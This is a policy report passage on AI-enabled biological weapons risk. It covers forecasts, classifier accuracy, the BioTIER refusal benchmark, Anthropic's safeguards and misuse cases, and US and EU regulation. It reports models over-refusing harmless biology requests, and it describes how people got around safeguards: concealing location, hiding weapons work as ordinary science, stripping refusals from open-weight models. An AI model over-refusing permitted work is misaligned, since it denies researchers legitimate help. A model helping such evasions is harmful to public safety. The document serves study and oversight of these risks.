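Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the GovAI model and supplied their own figures. Their median estimate was that the first scenario would raise the annual probability of an epidemic from 0.1% to 0.6%, fairly close to Righetti's result. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and may have anchored on it, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be. Individual answers varied so much that some reviewers' ranges for the same input did not overlap.

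Parry and colleagues found even more disagreement in a larger group of 77 forecasters, who had not seen the model. They asked the forecasters for the probability that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

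Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in a 2022 forecasting tournament generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than specialists did. The two groups gave the most similar estimates for natural pathogens, so they disagree largely about what people might do.

Evidence can narrow such disagreements. After Parry and colleagues told the forecasters how the Active Site trial had turned out and what others had predicted, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their forecast, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the answers moved closer together. This may be partly because people copied one another, which would not make the forecasts more accurate.

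### Forecasts of when AI would reach a threshold

Forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on written tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Most of them expected AI to match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

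The forecasters in the Active Site study made the opposite mistake, expecting AI to help novices far more than it did. Virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast that 40% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks. Superforecasters predicted 16%, and the actual figure was 5.2%. The groups were too small to show that forecasting skill explained the difference between them. Together, the surveys suggest that people underestimated how quickly models would learn to answer questions and overestimated how much that would help a novice at the bench.

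This makes the experts' risk estimates hard to use. In the earlier survey, the median expert put the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the test. Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters after o3 had done so, and the median was still 0.3%. The two panels contained different people and answered slightly different questions, so the comparison is rough. The most likely explanation is that the experts had treated the test as a sign of much broader abilities, which o3 lacked despite its score.

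Whether a model has crossed a company's risk threshold is harder to check than its test scores. In 2025 OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. That July it treated ChatGPT agent as having reached this threshold, but it did so as a precaution, so the decision doesn't show that the forecast was right.

### Predictions that events can prove wrong

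*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, makes nine predictions about how the first major terrorist attack with AI might happen. The predictions are falsifiable, meaning that events could prove them wrong.

Estimating harm requires clear definitions. In Pazzanese's (2026) interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Stephen Casper defined a major event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Casper expects the danger to come mainly from biology, chemistry or cyberattacks, and thinks a very large attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards.

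If investigators found that the attackers had relied on a closed model with strong safeguards, the prediction about models would be wrong. This is a fair test only if somebody defines "poor safeguards" before an attack, because any safeguard that has just failed will look poor. Because the prediction is about how an attack would happen, testing it can't show whether the annual probability of an epidemic is closer to 0.15% or 1.05%.

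Broader forecasts have a similar limit. In mid-2026 the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Respondents were thinking mostly of infrastructure failures and cyberattacks, so such an event could easily happen without providing any evidence about biological weapons.

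Researchers can check the inputs to a risk model much sooner than its final answer. After learning the Active Site result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They also said in advance how a surprising result would change their forecasts. If 25% succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, a fivefold difference, their median forecast of a major outbreak would slightly more than double, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

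## Checking safeguards and looking for real misuse

Righetti's first scenario assumes that nobody adds safeguards, so a government can't use it to judge how much protection existing safeguards provide. Assessors can find out by testing those safeguards directly and looking for signs that people are trying to misuse the models.

### Layers of protection

Developers combine several safeguards because each one has gaps:

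| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests | The model may misjudge a request |
| Classifiers | A separate, smaller model reads requests and answers and blocks those its rules cover | Harmful work may fall outside the rules |
| Account monitoring | Software and investigators look for patterns across many conversations | They may notice only after the user has received help |
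| Verified access | The developer vets users before giving them a less restricted version | Identity is easier to check than intent |
| Security for model weights | The developer guards the files that contain the trained model | Nobody can undo a theft |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them gets the model without the company's classifiers, monitoring or access checks. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic recommends that the whole industry aim to keep the theft of weights from significantly raising the risk of catastrophic harm, even if malicious insiders have a high level of access.

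Monitoring conflicts with privacy because investigators can't examine conversations that nobody has kept. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a compromise for business customers, which the company plans to release in stages from autumn 2026. Each customer keeps the records in cloud storage that it controls, and by default its own staff do any human review. This protects confidential work, but detecting misuse then depends partly on how willing a customer is to investigate its own employees.

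### Missed harm and false alarms

A classifier can miss a harmful request (a false negative) or block a harmless one (a false positive). As with screening in an automated laboratory, a stricter classifier produces fewer false negatives but more false positives.

When misuse is rare, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that a company receives 10 million biology requests a month and that 100 of them, or one in 100,000, are dangerous. The classifier catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore catches 95 dangerous requests, misses five and flags about 100,000 harmless ones. The chance that a flagged request is dangerous is:

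P(dangerous, given a flag) = (0.00001 × 0.95) / (0.00001 × 0.95 + 0.99999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00095

Only about one alert in 1,050 flags a dangerous request. Catching all 100 dangerous requests would improve this only to about one in 1,000, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would improve it to about one in 106.

How the company should respond to an alert depends on these odds. Sending a harmless question to a weaker model is a minor inconvenience for the user, so the company may accept a thousand such errors for every dangerous request it stops. It could not reasonably ban a thousand innocent users to catch one guilty one, so it needs further checks before taking more serious action. If a second, independent check kept 80% of the dangerous alerts and 1% of the harmless ones, investigators would receive 76 dangerous requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about one in 14 would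 be dangerous. Investigators would not see the other 19 dangerous requests, but the classifier would already have blocked them.

People who ask more questions are also more likely to be blocked by mistake. With a 1% false alarm rate, a biology student who sends 100 harmless requests has a 63% chance of at least one block (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), if the errors are independent.

### Testing refusals with BioTIER

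A test of safeguards has to measure both how often a model answers dangerous questions and how often it refuses harmless ones, because a model that refused every question would otherwise get a perfect score. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from SecureBio that measures both. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts, and each prompt went through three rounds of review.

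The prompts fall into three sets. The first has 249 prompts about narrow topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, and the researchers think models should refuse to answer these for practically everyone. The second has 149 prompts about dual-use research. A public model should refuse these, but a verified scientist should be able to get answers. The remaining 144 prompts cover harmless biology, including general questions that sound dangerous, and a model should always answer them.

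The researchers ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models from ten developers. Three other language models were used to classify each answer, by majority vote, as containing what the user had asked for or not. A vague answer that left out the requested content counted as a refusal, but a full answer with a warning attached did not.

Depending on the model, between 5.6% and 96.4% of the 398 prompts that a public model should refuse were refused. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rate on the 398 prompts, wrongly answering only about 14, but it answered just 76.3% of the harmless prompts, wrongly refusing about 34.

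Sonnet 4.6's mistakes were concentrated in harmless prompts close to the boundary, which BioTIER includes in large numbers to find where each model starts refusing, so the result doesn't mean that Sonnet 4.6 blocks a quarter of ordinary biology questions. The benchmark's mix of prompts is also very different from real traffic. Almost three quarters should be refused, compared with one in 100,000 in the example above, so its scores can't be used to estimate what share of a company's alerts would be false.

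Safeguards can also change after a model's release. Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models in July 2026, weeks after the first run. Claude Opus 4.8 still refused about 95% of the prompts it should have refused. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%. All four answered almost the same share of harmless prompts as before. Nearly all of Gemini's refusals in July came from a filter outside the model, whereas none had in May, so Google had made the product considerably safer with little effect on legitimate users. Because safeguards can change this quickly, refusal scores should be reported with the test date, and a regulator who tests a model only once may soon have outdated information.

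Safeguards failed on one topic in nearly every model, and most models answered every prompt about it. The researchers have kept the topic secret. A company that tested only its own model might have assumed the failure was specific to that model, but comparing many models helped show that it was industry-wide.

The most permissive model tested in BioTIER answered 379 of the 398 prompts it should have refused. One company's strict policy therefore gives limited protection if another company's similarly capable model answers the same prompts. The danger depends on the quality of the answers, which BioTIER does not measure.

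BioTIER is also limited to single questions in English from users who are not trying to defeat the safeguards, so a high score does not show that a model would withstand a determined attacker. Separate exercises test that, and outsiders can do them better than the developer. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's August risk report that the UK AI Security Institute is much more effective at finding new weaknesses in the company's classifiers than Anthropic's other methods are.

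### Fable, Mythos and the cost of caution

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. Blocked questions went to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, so users usually still got an answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while the company built a more precise classifier. It also says the company's tests showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift.

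Researchers objected as soon as the model came out, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘Access versus catastrophe’* that the blocking became a running joke, and some users complained that harmless requests had stopped their sessions halfway through a task.

In August 2026 Anthropic released a new classifier that blocked about 85% fewer biology requests in the company's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the rules that separate permitted from restricted content, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Users can now get help with topics such as symptoms, laboratory results and biology lessons. Fable still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes Fable unsuitable for professional biology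 research and drug development.

The 85% figure covers only false alarms. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use requests, but it gave no figure for how many it misses. In the earlier example, an 85% cut would reduce the false alarms from 100,000 to 15,000. If the classifier still caught 95 dangerous requests, the change would be a clear improvement. If it caught only 85, the company would have avoided 8,500 false alarms for each additional dangerous request it missed. That might be a good trade-off for requests that would give an attacker little help, and a terrible one for requests that could lead to an epidemic.

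Scientists who need the restricted capabilities have to apply for access. Anthropic offers them Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1, through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. Safeguards in other fields stay in place. In September 2026 only a set of US organisations had access, but Anthropic planned to include others in the US and abroad. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the newer version is also limited to vetted organisations.

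OpenAI is building a similar programme for selected institutions that have service agreements with it. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that before granting access, the company considers governance and safety, including an institution's biosafety and security controls. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

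Tiered access lets a developer keep a strict filter for the public without denying the model to every biologist. It works less well for scientists whose institutions are small, unfamiliar to the company or in a disfavored country, even if their work is harmless. Marshall and colleagues also warn that oversight varies between institutions and that confirming someone's identity does not establish their intentions. Verified users therefore still need monitoring.

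### Eleven months without classifiers

A safeguard can work well in tests and still fail because it isn't switched on. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biology classifiers had not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

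Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admitted that the screening at many of these vendors could not have stopped even CB-1 actors, meaning those seeking known weapons. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than only rate prepared answers.

The fault also turned off the logging of flagged conversations, so it removed two layers at once. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of harmful requests and monitoring misses 20%. If the layers fail independently, only 1% of harmful requests get past both (0.05 × 0.20). If one fault disables both layers, all of them get through. An extra layer therefore protects much less than the multiplication suggests if it shares equipment or settings with another layer.

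Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from authorised red-teaming, which left 62, or about 5%, with neither explanation. Few alerts may therefore deserve a closer look. The small number is reassuring, but the review depended on another model's judgement, and the number of harmful messages that model missed can't be worked out from its flags.

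The discovery changed Anthropic's view of both its past and current risk. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the August assessment as a retroactive downgrade of February's "very low" rating for known weapons. Mowshowitz gives the new rating for biological risk as low, but not negligible.

The company had found no evidence of a weapon, and its models were no more capable than it had thought, but it had learned that its February rating assumed protections that were partly missing. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the greatest concern is the likelihood of other such gaps, and adds that these mistakes often last a long time and affect many conversations. An assessor should therefore ask how well each safeguard performs in tests and what share of all traffic it covers, including traffic from staff and contractors. A company could check coverage by regularly sending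 harmless test messages through every route to its models and confirming that the classifiers flag them.

### Five cases of possible misuse

In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could help develop biological weapons. None involved Fable or Mythos. The company withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries because it thought identifying them could put them at risk.

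The evidence that worried Anthropic was partly about the science and partly about who was doing it:

| Case | What raised concern, apart from the science | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The work was planned at a military research institute | Blocked the original requests, though Claude later gave editorial help with related documents |
| 2 | The user concealed their identity, and the group probably had the materials for the experiments | Kept the work off the stronger models, which limited the help to mostly clerical tasks |
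| 3 | The work was planned at a state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities | Did not block it, and Claude drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
| 4 | The state supported the work, and official assessments had raised concerns about similar research in that country | Mostly did not intervene |
| 5 | The work belonged to a national programme, and the user asked for deliberately vague progress reports | Mostly did not intervene |

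In the last two cases, the classifiers were working as designed. Anthropic had built them to keep novices from getting help with known weapons, but these scientists were doing new research that could also lead to medicines. The company concludes that classifiers alone can't separate good from bad uses of such work, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

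The cases are good evidence for the first conclusion, but they also show that the second will be hard to carry out. All five involved working scientists, some backed by credible institutions, so a programme that checked only whether applicants were real scientists at real laboratories might have admitted them. It would also have to judge the institution and the purpose of the work.

### Why intent remained unclear

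Each piece of evidence had an innocent explanation. The science was dual-use, and Koblentz pointed out that a military laboratory is not proof of a weapons programme. Anthropic thinks that someone who openly asks for a weapon is probably not very sophisticated, while a capable programme would make its requests look like ordinary science.

The users broke the company's rules by hiding their location to get around controls that keep people in certain countries from using Claude. This is weak evidence that they were building a weapon, because a cancer researcher in one of those countries would have to do the same. Their requests for vague progress reports are stronger evidence, since a researcher would not need such reports to get access, though commercial or official secrecy could also explain the requests.

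Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in states it considers adversarial. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes all 35 as potentially concerning, which overstates the finding. If most scientists who hide their location are doing ordinary work, treating concealment as a warning sign will produce many false alarms, as an oversensitive classifier does.

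Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether the research in the first case "was meant to be weaponised" (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). It acted anyway because missing a real weapons programme could have severe consequences.

Anthropic banned the accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. In the first case, it also worked with partners to shut down the networks involved and shared its findings with governments and the other AI companies affected, but the operator was back within days. In the fourth and fifth cases, Anthropic said it banned the users for breaking its rules on where Claude is available, so it did not have to decide whether they meant harm. This is practical for a company, but those rules would not apply to a user in a permitted country who asked the same questions.

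### How outsiders read the cases

Two outside experts who reviewed Anthropic's account before publication took the cases seriously. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, told Volz that they were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Weber wants companies to give only trusted researchers access to such capabilities. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the findings supported concerns that malicious actors were covertly using AI, and that seemingly legitimate research could let them "hide in plain sight".

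Weber's description goes further than the published evidence. Anthropic established that scientists with apparent links to states had covertly used its models for dual-use work, but not that they were developing weapons. Weber may still be right about some of them. The published cases also can't show how common such work is, because the company chose them as notable examples rather than at random.

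Outsiders can do little to check the account. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes a social media user who complained that the media repeat Anthropic's unverifiable claims without asking meaningful questions. Judging by the public evidence, the complaint is fair. Publishing the details could expose innocent scientists and help malicious ones, so it would be better for independent experts to examine the underlying records in confidence and report whether they support the company's conclusions.

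Anthropic knew of no other private company that had published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected that "we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction," according to Common Dreams.

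## Legal duties on AI developers

Casar's complaint is largely right about American law. As of early December 2026, no federal AI statute requires developers to test a model for biological risk or lets officials block its release. California requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety rules, and New York and Illinois will do the same from January 2027. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce biological risk, and it can keep a model off the European market.

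### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to a European Commission press release quoted by ASIS International, a security industry association, such risks include "lowering barriers for the development of chemical or biological weapons", and developers must assess and mitigate them.

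Independent experts have written a code of practice that explains how to do this. The European Commission describes the code as voluntary, but developers that don't sign it must still comply with the Act and find another way to demonstrate compliance. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, the code singles out four risks for particular attention, one of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Companies that sign commit to assessing these four risks before each major decision, such as a release or a large training run.

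Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), companies assessing a model should also consider the software that others may foreseeably combine with it and the computing power available when it runs. In biology, this would include an agent that can operate protein-design tools.

Before putting a model on the market, a company that has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sends the EU's AI Office a report on the risks it found and what it did about them. It must also report serious incidents, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP.

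The code also requires independent outside evaluators, but *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes two exemptions. A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. Both exemptions could matter in biology, because few people know how to run a good biological trial and gradual change could go unnoticed across a chain of "similarly safe" models.

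The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

### State laws in the United States

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers "frontier models", defined as those that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is ten times the European figure. The law's main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must each publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and test thresholds for catastrophic risk, use outside evaluators and protect unreleased model weights.

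By the time it releases a new frontier model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders were involved. It can redact details to protect public safety, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

SB 53 lets each company choose its own threshold and holds the company to it, without prescribing a biological test or a pass mark. This gives some legal force to policies that were previously only promises, but a vague threshold is hard to violate. The law also makes it harder to change a threshold quietly, because a large developer must publish the new version of its framework, with a justification, within 30 days of any material change. Anthropic's rewording of its threshold for novel weapons would need such a justification if the change counted as material.

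New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), copies much of California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can add reporting requirements without a new law. The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so a first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

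Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026, with the same penalties as New York's. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the law also takes effect in January 2027, but its requirement for outside audits starts a year later. New York's legislature had also passed an audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). An Illinois auditor will check whether a company follows its own standards, so a company with lax standards could pass.

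### What counts as a catastrophic risk

California and New York define catastrophic risk in nearly identical words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of contribution count, and the one that concerns biology is "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a weapon. The threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries is far lower than the 10,000 deaths in Righetti's model or the death tolls of the pandemics that RAND considered.

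"Expert-level" may be a harder standard to meet than the companies' own thresholds. A model could reach Anthropic's lower biological threshold by significantly helping a person with basic training, even if its advice wasn't as good as an expert's. A company might then have to strengthen its protections under its own policy while its lawyers argued that the model posed no catastrophic risk under state law.

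Both states exclude information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. In effect, the baseline for uplift is the internet without chatbots, so a developer cannot excuse a new model by pointing out that last year's chatbots gave the same help.

Stolen model weights count as a reportable incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, and misuse counts only once it has caused catastrophic harm. The five cases of possible misuse that Anthropic published in September and its eleven months without classifiers probably would not have qualified, because nobody is known to have been hurt. Regulators who rely on these reports would therefore learn little about near misses, which make up almost all the evidence on biological risk.

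### The main federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of duties. The highest applies to companies with revenue above $5 billion that have also spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years.

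Those companies would have to hire an independent, government-licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. The verifier would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This is much harder to judge than whether a company follows its own rules, and forecasters disagree too widely about biological risk for anyone to do it with much precision.

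The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, so the burden of proof would fall on the government, whereas Anthropic took on that burden itself when it added protections to Claude Opus 4. Evidence as uncertain as Anthropic had then would be unlikely to support an emergency order.

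| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force from January 2027 | Bill |
| Biological help that counts | Expert-level, and not available from public non-AI sources | Same as California | Not otherwise publicly available |
| Outside checks | Company describes its own approach | Same as California | Annual audits; licensed verifiers for the largest companies |
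| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| Power to suspend a model | No | No | **Yes** |

Because the FRONTIER Act's penalties are daily, a violation that lasted 30 days could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million in California if a court treated it as a single violation. The bill also defines an incident more broadly. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the definition's four triggers require no harm.

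In exchange, states could not impose their own new duties on the same subjects. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to this and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers, whom California's law protects. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan replies that the bill overrides only state rules on catastrophic risk, and that this narrower scope won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge. But the state rules that matter for biological weapons are those on catastrophic risk, so narrowing the bill does not answer the objection to overriding them.

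Senate negotiators were drafting a separate bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would create a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill would also let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. Ted Cruz, one of three senators leading the negotiations, said the talks concerned biological or nuclear threats. The negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have.

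### Too weak or too self-serving

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of Anthropic's own AI safety bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would not have required evaluators to hold a licence, and would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called this weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

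The advocates have a good case on biology, because persuasive evidence about biological risk is slow to collect, as the Active Site trial showed. Anthropic's draft would have required officials to persuade a court before they could block anything, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act first and defend the order afterwards.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed further measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the leading companies and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (2026) from Axios, meaning that an industry has shaped the rules to suit itself,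 often by burdening smaller rivals.

Sacks's charge is weaker if the rules apply only to the largest companies and exempt their small rivals, as the strictest parts of the FRONTIER Act would. But large companies could also benefit from a national law that replaced stricter state laws. Anthropic's draft was open to that criticism, both from those who call the company's proposals too weak and from those who call them self-serving.

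### Government testing

AI developers in the United States may decline government testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, consults with companies about risks only if they agree. Bettelheim and Owens report growing calls to replace these voluntary consultations with government review in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (2026). Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told them the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks. A June 2026 executive order set up reviews of advanced AI, but these are also voluntary and mainly concern cybersecurity, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

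The UK AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation. It runs question sets and red-team exercises on models that companies share with it. It has been particularly good at finding weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers, which gives companies a practical reason to take part. But participation is voluntary, and companies that expect bad results or have done little testing have the most reason to stay away.

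California's law puts some pressure on developers to use outside evaluators, since their published reports must state how far those evaluators were involved. The European Commission can now evaluate a model whether or not its developer volunteers it. US Senate negotiators have not yet agreed on who should run the tests. Stan reports that Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wants any agreement to require developers to work with government experts.

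### Open-weight models

Most of these powers depend on the developer still controlling its model, and a developer loses that control over an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A regulator could order the developer to take the files down, but that would not affect the copies already downloaded.

Zhang cites an Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed models by six months to a year. When OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Other companies' open-weight models did about as well.

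The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the EU exempts some open-source models from its transparency rules, but not those with systemic risk. California's law also covers open-weight releases, because it defines deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify. But a developer can publish its safety report on the same day as the weights, so the state may not learn the test results until it is too late to act on them.

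Legal duties are harder to apply to people who modify an open-weight model. Someone who removes the model's refusals would probably not count as a frontier developer in California or New York, because doing so takes very little computing compared with the original training. In California, the original developer can also release a frontier model without publishing a framework or any biological test results if it earns less than $500 million a year.

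Zhang notes that governments recognise restrictions on open-weight release as one of the strongest safeguards, but that nobody has established a clear procedure for imposing them. An official would need to be confident in the evidence to block a release in advance, and current tests rarely justify that confidence. David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

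### One model under these rules

Suppose a Californian company with annual revenue of $6 billion has spent $12 billion on AI development in three years. In December 2026 it finishes a closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Tests show the model has reached the company's lower biological threshold, which covers help with known weapons. Nobody has misused the model. The company has signed the EU's code and wants to sell the model in America and Europe.

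| Jurisdiction | Who learns the result | Who could stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| California | The public, in a summary on or before release day | Nobody in the state government |
| New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | The public, in a similar summary | Nobody in either state government |
| European Union | The AI Office, before the model goes on sale | The Commission, within the EU |
| US federal government, now | Nobody, unless the company volunteers it | Nobody, under any federal AI statute |
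| US federal government, under the FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Department and the company's verifier | The Secretary of Commerce, if the risk is imminent |

California might learn of the risks slightly earlier if the company's own staff are using the model. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months. That summary is confidential, and the office can't order the company to act on it.

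The company's framework would require stronger protections before release. If the company skipped them, California's attorney general could sue it for up to $1 million, or about 0.02% of its annual revenue. In Europe, it could be fined up to $180 million if skipping them also broke the AI Act.

Reaching the threshold would probably not justify an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act if the safeguards worked. The Secretary would have a stronger case if the company planned to publish the weights, but would need to act before anyone downloaded them.

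The duties also depend on how much computing is used to train the model. If the company had trained an equally capable model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the model would fall below the thresholds in the California and New York laws and the FRONTIER Act, and no American law described here would require the company to publish its biological test results. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier might one day need their own law. The EU's rules would still apply, because their threshold is 10²⁵ operations.

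## Controls on genetic material, laboratories and weapons

Controls on weapons, DNA and laboratories apply regardless of which AI model a person used, including an open-weight or stolen one, and how much computing power its developer used. They apply equally to someone who used no AI.

### What the Biological Weapons Convention forbids

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention defines biological weapons by their purpose. Among other things, it bans "weapons, equipment or means of delivery" designed to use biological agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

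The ban on means of delivery also depends on purpose. A company that builds self-driving vehicles to carry parcels isn't making a prohibited means of delivery, however well its AI navigates. A state that adapted one of those vehicles to carry a biological weapon would breach the Convention. If the state used the vehicle unchanged, it might argue that the vehicle wasn't designed for hostile use, but it would still breach the Convention by having the weapon.

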